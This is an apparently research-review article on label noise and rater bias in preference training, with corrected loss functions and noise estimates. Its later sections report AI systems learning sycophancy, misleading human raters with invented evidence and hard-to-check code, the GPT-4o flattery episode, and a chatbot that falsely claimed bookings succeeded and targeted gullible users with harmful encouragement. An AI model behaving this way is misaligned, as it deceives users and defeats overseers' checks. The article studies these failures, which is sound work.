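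**Tutoring.** Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, asked people and models which of two replies would better help a student who had made a mistake. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human label on 58% to 66% of 337 pairs, depending on the prompt, and all three combined reached 67%. The four human annotators agreed well (kappa 0.72).

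Most of these pairs were close, and the annotators could call both replies good or both poor, so ties may account for part of the gap. The annotators also valued hints that led the student forward in steps, and sometimes preferred such a reply even if it didn't identify the mistake. A model can learn much of what the annotators valued. A reward model with only half a billion parameters reached 74% on a human preference test after training on ranked replies and pairs written to differ in one teaching quality. However, the annotators had computing degrees, and the study did not measure whether students learned more from the replies the annotators chose.

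**Research proposals.** Models have the most difficulty matching experts' judgements where the experts themselves disagree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a language model. Their first scores agreed on only 53% of pairs. After they discussed their differences, agreement was 68% for scores they felt strongly confident about. Keeping only the 92 pairs with a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale raised it to 77%. On those pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Almost all the models' results were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

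Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this happens because models give too much weight to how directly each proposal answers the question when both answer the same one.

*InsightPro* (2026) reports a better result for a newer model. Three experts rated 72 research ideas, and GPT-6 Astra's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs, compared with 0.57 between the experts. The exception was soundness, on which the experts also agreed least. This task was probably easier than the one in *TASTE*, where all the proposals came from one model. The ideas in *InsightPro* came from six systems, so a judge could score well by recognising which systems were better.

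Neither study shows whether the models or the experts were right when they disagreed, because nobody carried out the proposed research. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough time to form a considered view.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures outcomes rather than agreement with experts. People and models designed experiments for eight AI research tasks, and the same coding agent carried out all the models' plans. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments is a different skill from choosing between proposals, but the result is a reason not to assume a model is wrong whenever it disagrees with an expert.

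### Training on both kinds of label

Human labels are expensive and AI labels may be biased, so one option is to combine a few human labels with many AI labels. Lee and colleagues tried mixing them in 2023 and saw no improvement over human labels alone. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) instead uses the human labels to correct the AI ones, and reports better policies than simple mixing produces.

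For example, suppose a model labels 10,000 pairs of answers and prefers the longer answer in 70% of them. People label 1,000 of the same pairs and prefer the longer answer in 62%. Replacing the model's labels with human ones on those 1,000 pairs lowers the overall preference only to 69%, so most of the bias remains. Subtracting the measured difference of 8 points from the model's 70% gives 62%.

The correction is worthwhile only if the model agrees with people on most individual pairs, because otherwise the measured difference is too uncertain. In this example, if the model and people disagree on 30% of pairs, the corrected figure is slightly less precise than the one from the 1,000 human labels alone, so the other 9,000 AI labels add nothing. If they disagree on only 10%, the corrected figure's margin of error is about 30% smaller than that of the human-only figure.

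## Random label errors in chat-model preference data

Correcting random errors in chat data requires knowing how common they are, but projects usually measure only how often labellers agree. Casper and colleagues cite an Anthropic language-model project that reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and crowd workers in 2022. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time that year.

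### From agreement to accuracy

An agreement rate implies an error rate if every pair has one right answer and labellers err independently. Two labellers who are each right with probability a will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

At 73% agreement, a is 0.84, so each labeller is wrong on 16% of pairs, although the two disagree on 27%. Anthropic's figure is harder to convert because researchers and crowd workers may differ in accuracy. Each would be right about 75% of the time if they were equally accurate, but the workers would be right 63% of the time if the researchers were always right.

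Papers often report "noise rates" without this conversion. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) lists a rate of 19% to 37% for human labels on a 2023 chat benchmark. These look like plain disagreement rates, since they equal 100% minus the 81% and 63% agreement that *MindTailor* cites for a human benchmark from that year. By the formula above, 19% disagreement implies that only 11% of labels are wrong.

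Both assumptions often fail. Many pairs have no right answer, because the two replies are about equally good or suit different readers. Suppose half of the pairs are like this and labellers choose at random on them, but agree on 96% of the rest. Overall agreement is then 73%, even though each labeller is right 98% of the time on pairs with a right answer.

Labellers can also make the same mistakes, which makes their labels look more accurate than they are. If something about the worse answer misleads them on a tenth of the pairs, so that they are right on those pairs 16% of the time instead of 84%, their agreement stays at 73% but their overall accuracy falls from 84% to 77%.

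### Noise estimates for public datasets

In May 2026, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
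| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP (from Reddit votes) | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The estimates come from Cleanlab, a software library that compares each label with a classifier's prediction and flags labels that contradict a confident prediction. Nobody judged the flagged answers again, so the estimates depend on the classifier being right. The paper does not specify which model made the predictions.

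The high figure for HH-RLHF may come partly from how the researchers prepared the data. The dataset has about 161,000 training pairs, and 321,600 is about twice that, which suggests that they split each pair and labelled one answer "good" and the other "bad". Splitting pairs creates apparent errors even when every comparison is right, because a good answer is labelled "bad" if it loses to a better one. If both answers in a pair come from the same range of quality, a classifier that rates each answer's quality perfectly, but separately, will contradict 25% of the labels. Cleanlab would flag only the more confident of these contradictions.

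Another reason to doubt that 39% of Anthropic's comparisons are random errors is that even a perfect judge would then match only 61% of the labels. Yet Gao and colleagues list a language model that matched about 72% of these human labels. It could have exceeded 61% only by making some of the same mistakes as the labellers.

The low estimates may be too low, because a classifier trained on the labels can learn a consistent mistake. Its predictions then match the wrong labels, so Cleanlab doesn't flag them.

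### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can avoid unknown error rates by starting with labels they define as correct and flipping some of them. Gao and colleagues did this for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful answers in dialogue. They used a "gold" reward model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human labels, to provide the correct labels for pairs of outputs from T5-Large, a much smaller language model. They then flipped between 5% and 50% of those labels.

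They trained T5-Large on these labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that needs no separate reward model. DPO gives an answer y the score

$$R(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where π(y) is the probability that the policy in training gives to the answer, π₀(y) is the probability before training, and β sets how strongly the method holds the policy near its starting point. These scores go into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a reward model's output. Lowering the loss makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

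The gold model then compared the finished policy's answers with the starting model's. Below 30% wrong labels, each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat its starting model at 45% wrong labels but was slightly worse at 50%.

The 30-point loss in the paper's abstract applies only to very noisy data. Random flips at rate e shrink the right answer's lead among the labels from 100 points to 100 × (1 − 2e). Raising the error rate from 0% to 10% cuts the lead from 100 points to 80, and raising it from 40% to 50% cuts the lead from 20 points to 0.

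Gao and colleagues also tried two kinds of error that fall mostly on close pairs, and found them not significantly more or less harmful than random errors at the same overall rate. This is surprising, because mistakes on similar images did much less damage than random ones in the pole-balancing task. The reason may be that most pairs here were close anyway, since the same small model wrote both answers.

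Neither a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model nor more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced the harm. Removing close pairs helped when the errors fell on those pairs, even though it discarded over half of the data. It did not help against random flips, which are just as common on clear pairs. The filter also used the gold model's scores to find the close pairs, and a developer with such a model would hardly need the labels.

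### Wrong direction or wrong strength

Some datasets record how much better one answer is than the other. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, where people rated each pair on seven levels from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). The researchers corrupted the ratings either by moving them one level up or down, with equal chance, or by replacing them with a random level. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

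| Ratings changed | Accuracy, moved one level | Accuracy, replaced at random | Flip rate equivalent to replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 0% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 25% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 50% |

The last column is calculated. A random replacement reverses a preference three times in seven, keeps its direction three times in seven and produces a tie once in seven. Replacing half of the ratings therefore leaves the right answer with the same lead over the wrong one as flipping a quarter of them.

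Moving a rating by one level can create or break a tie but never reverses a preference, which explains why it did so little harm. The shifts go up as often as down and so average out, although the paper calls them "systematic". The experiment does not cover labellers who consistently lean one way. Differences of two or three points in the table probably mean little, since the model trained entirely on shifted ratings scored slightly higher than the one trained on clean ratings.

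Random replacement reduced accuracy more in some categories than in others. With half of the ratings replaced, accuracy fell only from 90% to 88% on safety questions, but it fell from 73% to 64% on difficult chat questions. All of these figures are for reward models, which Afsharrad and colleagues did not use to train policies.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If errors are random and their rate is known, a change to the loss can cancel their average effect. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted the standard correction from earlier work on classifiers. Let ℓ(A) be the ordinary loss when the label favours answer A, and ℓ(B) the loss when it favours B. The aim is to find corrected losses, written with a hat, that equal the ordinary loss on the true label when averaged over random flips. If the true label is A, the data show A with probability 1 − e and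 B with probability e. This gives one equation for each possible true label:

$$(1-e)\,\hat\ell(A) + e\,\hat\ell(B) = \ell(A)$$

$$e\,\hat\ell(A) + (1-e)\,\hat\ell(B) = \ell(B)$$

Multiply the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtract. The terms in $\hat\ell(B)$ cancel, and since (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, the result is

$$\hat\ell(A) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(A) - e\,\ell(B)}{1-2e}$$

The formula for B is the same with the letters swapped. The corrected loss is (1 − e) times the loss on the given label, minus e times the loss on the opposite label, all divided by (1 − 2e).

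Suppose 30% of labels are flipped and the reward model scores A one point above B. The ordinary loss is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for one favouring B. The corrected losses are −0.44 and 2.06. If the true label favours A, the corrected loss averages 0.7 × (−0.44) + 0.3 × 2.06 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss on the clean label.

The drawback of the correction is greater variance. The two corrected losses are 2.5 points apart instead of 1, so each flip moves the total much further. In general, at an error rate of e, the correction multiplies the difference by 1/(1 − 2e) and the variance by 1/(1 − 2e)². Chowdhury and colleagues show that the number of labels needed for a given quality of policy rises by roughly the same factor as the variance, which is 1.6 at a 10% error rate, 6.25 at 30% and 100 at 45%.

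### Why label smoothing does something else

Label smoothing is a common alternative that adds the loss on the opposite label instead of subtracting it:

$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(A) = (1-e)\,\ell(A) + e\,\ell(B)$$

The next table compares the two methods with the ordinary loss and the 2017 allowance for random answers, all set for 30% flips. The second column gives the score gap each method learns from unlimited data when the true gap between two answers is 1. The later columns show how strongly a single label pushes the model to widen the gap in the label's favour when the model already scores one answer 5 points above the other.

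| Method | Gap learned | Push from a label that agrees | Push from a label that contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing | 0.15 | −0.29 | 0.69 |
| 2017 allowance | 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Corrected loss | 1 | 0.76 | 1.74 |

Random flips have already shrunk the gap to 0.37, and label smoothing shrinks it further. Smoothing helps by stopping the model from becoming too confident about any single label, because training starts to narrow the gap once it is wide.

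The corrected loss has the opposite weakness. It keeps rewarding a wider gap even when the model's ranking already matches the label. A network that can memorise individual pairs can therefore reduce this loss without limit by widening the gaps, including on pairs with wrong labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods on a simple task, completing film reviews so that they sound positive. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward, and policies trained on clean data scored 0.99. With 40% of 10,000 labels flipped, DPO scored 0.88 with the ordinary loss, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with the correction. When they trained a reward model first and then a policy with PPO, the scores were 0.78, 0.87 and 0.94, in the same order. The correction scored highest with both methods, while label smoothing improved PPO's score but lowered DPO's.

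These conditions suited the correction because the researchers had removed close pairs, the flips were completely random, and the flip rate was known. The advantage was smaller on Anthropic's dialogue data, where they assumed a flip rate of 10%. Training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model improved its win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 51% with the correction, 46% with the ordinary loss and 39% with label smoothing.

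### When hard pairs are mislabelled more often

The correction uses one error rate for every pair, but people presumably make more mistakes on hard pairs. If labellers mislabel 2% of clear pairs and 38% of hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each, the average error rate is 20%, so a developer sets e to 0.2.

| | Clear pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True preference for the better answer | 90% | 70% |
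| Share of labels favouring it | 88% | 55% |
| Preference after correction with e = 0.2 | 114% | 58% |

On clear pairs, the correction overshoots to a preference of 114%. No score gap can produce that, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. On hard pairs, the correction is too weak, and the learned gap is 0.32 instead of 0.85. The policy will then give too much weight to whatever distinguishes the clear pairs and too little to whatever distinguishes the hard ones.

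Like the 2017 allowance, a single rate also cannot help where most labels favour the worse answer, and usually widens that answer's lead.

### Learning an error rate for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, replace the single rate with an estimate for each pair. If p is the probability the model gives to the labelled preference, their loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big]$$

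This has the same form as the 2017 allowance, but ε depends on the pair. A small statistical model predicts ε from the answers' lengths, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart their scores are. The language model first trains briefly on the labels, and then training alternates between the two models. If labels on long answers keep contradicting what the language model has learned from other pairs, ε rises for long answers. At ε = 0.5 the label has no effect, and above that the method reverses it.

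The researchers tested this by flipping labels according to text features. They compared DPO policies on accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the policy's own scores favour the better answer, and on win rate against the starting model, as judged by a language model. The table gives accuracy first, then win rate, for policies trained from Pythia-1B, a small language model. HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic's dialogue data with much larger differences between preferred and rejected answers.

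| Method | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped | HH_Golden, no flips | HH_Golden, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 68% / 67% | 52% / 64% | 99% / 87% | 59% / 27% |
| Label smoothing | 67% / 67% | 54% / 67% | 99% / 88% | 61% / 49% |
| Correction with one rate | 70% / 66% | 48% / 58% | 97% / 77% | 57% / 54% |
| Rate for each pair | 73% / 67% | 71% / 70% | 100% / 89% | 99% / 79% |

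With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, the single-rate correction did worse than the ordinary loss on both measures. The pair-dependent loss lost almost no accuracy on either dataset. It also did best with larger models. At the 40% flip rate, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B won 69% of comparisons when trained with this loss and 56% when trained with the ordinary one.

Accuracy was a poor measure of answer quality. On UltraFeedback, the ordinary loss produced a policy that barely distinguished good answers from bad ones but still beat its starting model 64% of the time. On HH_Golden, by contrast, flipping 10% of the labels left accuracy at 94% but cut the win rate from 87% to 34%. An experiment that measures only accuracy could therefore miss most of the harm from label errors.

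These tests favour the method because length helped determine which labels were flipped, and the model that estimated the flips also used length. Xu and colleagues gave that model only the length features here to make the match less exact, but real mistakes may depend on something none of the features capture, such as whether a claim is true. In the results without added flips, which are closer to real conditions, the method improved accuracy on UltraFeedback by five points over the ordinary loss but did not improve the win rate.

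Noisy labels alone are generally not enough to determine the error rate for each kind of pair. If 60% of labels favour the longer of two answers, perhaps 60% of people really prefer it, or perhaps everyone does and 40% of the labels are wrong. Xu and colleagues' method relies on the assumption that what the model learns early in training is mostly right, so it could "correct" labels from people who have good reasons to judge long answers differently.

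### Using a few clean labels

In *CleanRM* (October 2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues resolve this ambiguity with a small set of labels known to be right. Their method works on answers marked individually as good (1) or bad (0), not on pairs. For each answer, it estimates two error rates: μ, the chance that a good answer gets marked bad, and ν, the chance that a bad answer gets marked good.

1. A small network guesses μ and ν for every noisy label.
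2. The system uses these guesses to undo the errors on average, replacing each label r with (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).
3. It matches the adjusted labels with clean labels on similar answers, and changes the guesses to make the two sets agree more closely.
4. It trains the reward model with a version of the corrected loss that uses both rates.

If 60% of a group of answers are good, μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.1, then 52% will be marked good. The second step turns this into (0.52 − 0.1)/0.7, which is 60% again.

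Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, with a different chance for each answer. They measured how well the reward models predicted clean test labels using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
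| Correction with one rate | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Filtering, no clean labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating separate rates made a large difference, especially on HelpSteer. However, most of the improvement over no correction did not require clean labels. The filtering method in the third row, from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, drops labels that conflict with those on similar answers.

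The better reward models also produced safer policies. With reward models trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF data, Qwen3-8B's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.67 with no correction, 0.73 with the filter and 0.79 with CleanRM. Gains on two other safety tests were similar or larger. None of these tests measures usefulness, so part of the improvement could come from refusing more often.

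The "clean" labels in this experiment were the datasets' original labels. The May 2026 paper justifies treating them as correct by citing Cleanlab's low estimated error rates for these three datasets, but those estimates depend on a classifier's judgement. A real project would have to get its clean labels another way, and a clean 5% could mean up to about 1,400 labels for a dataset the size of HelpSteer and 5,900 for one the size of PKU-SafeRLHF.

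Pan and colleagues suggest expert checks or repeated labelling. Repeated labelling removes independent errors but not shared ones, as with the crowd votes on robot clips. If labellers shared a mistake, the method would adjust the other labels to match it.

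## Raters who can be misled or flattered

A slight preference shared by labellers can cause a large change in the policy's behaviour, because training shifts the policy towards whichever kind of answer scores best. Taking a majority vote or correcting for randomly flipped labels does not remove a shared preference. In chat, an answer can also win approval by misleading or flattering people.

### How a slight preference grows

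Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of human preference data in which answers that matched a user's views were more likely to win. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with this preference. If policy training runs to completion, the probability of an answer y becomes

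$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

Here π₀(y) is the probability before training, R(y) is the reward model's score, and λ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the model can correct it or agree with it. Before training, the model agrees 20% of the time. Labellers choose the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.20/\lambda}$.

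| Penalty weight | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

The labels are the same in every row. Training that stops early will not reach these shares, but it moves towards them.

The starting model matters too. If it agreed with the false claim only 0.1% of the time, a penalty weight of 0.1 would raise that rate to 0.7%.

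Sycophancy can increase even if the reward model prefers corrections on average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 3. Agreeing answers average 0.3. With a penalty weight of 2, training lowers the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 17%. With a weight of 0.5, training raises it to 58%, and nearly all of those answers are the charming kind. A developer who checked only the more lightly trained policy, with the weight of 2, would conclude that training reduced sycophancy.

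In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and predicted which way behaviour would shift. They propose subtracting just enough from the score of agreeing answers to keep sycophancy at its starting level, which would be 0.20 in the first example. This requires recognising when the user is wrong, which may be as hard as judging the answer.

### Wrong answers that look right

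Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a model's errors harder to spot. They trained small language models on two tasks with known answers and had people judge the models' work before and after training.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (3,800 words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

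The raters were fairly skilled. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

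The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using one reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and another that learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they simulated a labeller. It approved any program that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between people.

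| | Reading, judged arguments | Reading, Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before / after | 42.9% / 58.5% | 40.8% / 48.2% | 31.3% / 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before / after | 41.0% / 65.1% | 46.7% / 70.2% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three set-ups, so the extra approval did not reflect better work. In the first, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They would have had to read nearly 1,300 words a minute to finish the passage in three minutes, so they had to rely on the argument. After training, the arguments were more consistent and supported wrong answers with more believable invented evidence.

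The trained model's programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on running tests. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. Raters made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, but not from carelessness, since they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540).

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness directly, as an oracle would. Correctness then improved, and raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem.

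### How ordinary was the training?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading model had little chance to learn to answer correctly. The system cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text.

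They repeated the training with Arena votes, using a newer model, the full passages and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. The missing text therefore explains much of why accuracy did not improve in the original experiment.

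Wen and colleagues defended the design as realistic because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and also found that the system had cut short about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

The reply did not repeat the human study. The corrected model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody measured whether its wrong answers had become more convincing. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute whether this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in normal training.

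The original result is good evidence for the narrower claim that a policy trained against a judge that cannot check facts can learn to fool real people who lack the time to check them. How often this happens in ordinary training depends on how often labellers face questions they cannot check.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

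OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from 2 May, explains that the update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

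OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

A hypothetical example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while user feedback scores it 2 points above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. At 60%, it scores 0.2 points higher, so training starts to favour flattery.

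OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes figures or a training run without the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from users' ratings. The ratings are a plausible cause because a thumbs-up, like a contractor's judgment of a short Pong clip, reflects how something seems at the time rather than how it turns out.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the flattery. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. This test relied partly on the same kind of judgement as the training, so a bias in that judgement would raise both the training and test scores. The single GPT-4 prompt in *AlpacaFarm* had the same weakness when it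 judged policies trained on its own labels.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user tests looked good.

### Simulated users who can be manipulated

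Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had simulated training on thumbs ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, as the chatbot. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on those ratings over several rounds.

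In one set of conversations, users wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give honest reports of the error low ratings, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another set, it learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence if the user seemed to want encouragement.

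Most real people would not reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of gullible or heavily dependent users, who approved of harmful encouragement, and independent users, who gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice.

Such a small minority can have this effect because the chatbot has information about the user before it replies. Suppose harmful encouragement earns +1 from a gullible user and −1 from anyone else. Encouraging everyone would lose 0.96 per conversation on average, so a chatbot that could not tell users apart would learn not to do it. If it can tell them apart, it can encourage only the gullible 2% and lose nothing with the rest. Paid labellers are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information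 about the person who will judge its answer.

Targeted behaviour is also hard to detect. If 2% of users are gullible, a random sample of 100 will contain two of them on average, and none 13% of the time. The chatbot trained with that share of gullible users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training examples, did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's test scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather.

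In the GPT-4o episode, as in the earlier simulation, training on users' immediate reactions made the chatbot agree with users more, and routine tests did not reveal this. The main difference is that GPT-4o's flattery was widespread enough for OpenAI to notice within days, while the simulated chatbot could limit its worst behaviour to 2% of users. OpenAI did not report deliberate lies or the targeting of vulnerable people, but it said that memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

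The problem was also easier to produce in the simulation than it would be in a real product. User ratings were the chatbot's only reward in the basic experiments, whereas OpenAI combined several signals. The researchers chose how many users were gullible and hinted at it in the users' backgrounds, though they report that the result did not depend on those particular hints. In one setting, users who followed harmful advice had a good experience and gave higher ratings, which the researchers call unrealistic. The study shows what a chatbot can learn from such users but cannot measure how many real users behave this way.

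### Ratings that contradict rankings

Flattery and persuasion exploit steady preferences, but other judgements change with how the question is asked. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had crowd workers judge 500 pairs of answers. Thirteen workers rated each answer separately from 1 to 7, and a different 13 compared the answers in each pair. Both groups could produce ties, the first by giving two answers the same rating.

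| Outcome for a pair of answers | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison gave the same result | 40.6% |
| One gave a winner and the other a tie | 45.0% |
| They gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two methods gave different results on 59.4% of pairs, mostly because only one of them produced a tie. When both picked a winner, they picked different ones about a third of the time. Given how often each method produced ties, they would have matched on 33% of pairs by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, is only 0.11.

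Some of this conflict is ordinary disagreement between people, since different workers used the two methods. The form of the question probably matters too, because GPT-3.5's judgements in the two forms conflicted on 58% of pairs, though again mostly through ties. Conflicts were more common when the answers were close in quality. In those cases, people may give more weight to accuracy in one form and to detail or readability in the other.

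The form of the question can also change which policy looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. They measured each policy's win rate against answers from an older OpenAI model.

| Human judges' method | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
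| Comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Training on comparisons had a clear advantage when people judged by comparing, but none when they gave ratings. A researcher who uses the same form of question for training and testing may therefore overestimate the benefit.

### Dropping inconsistent raters

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels do not express a preference. In one dataset, a person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One of them gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version.

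Such extreme changes were not typical. PluriHarms contained three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

The paper's details support smaller claims than its abstract, which says that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts average harm ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, and the 13 points is the difference between the two halves' average ratings. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

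They determined the verdicts by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote. Drawing only from the consistent half of the raters, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. It is unclear how these counts produce 18.6%. If there were about 150 prompts, 18.6% would be the two counts added together, and dropping the inconsistent raters would flip only about 11% of verdicts. Some prompts are also so close to the dividing line that dropping a random half of the raters might flip their verdicts.

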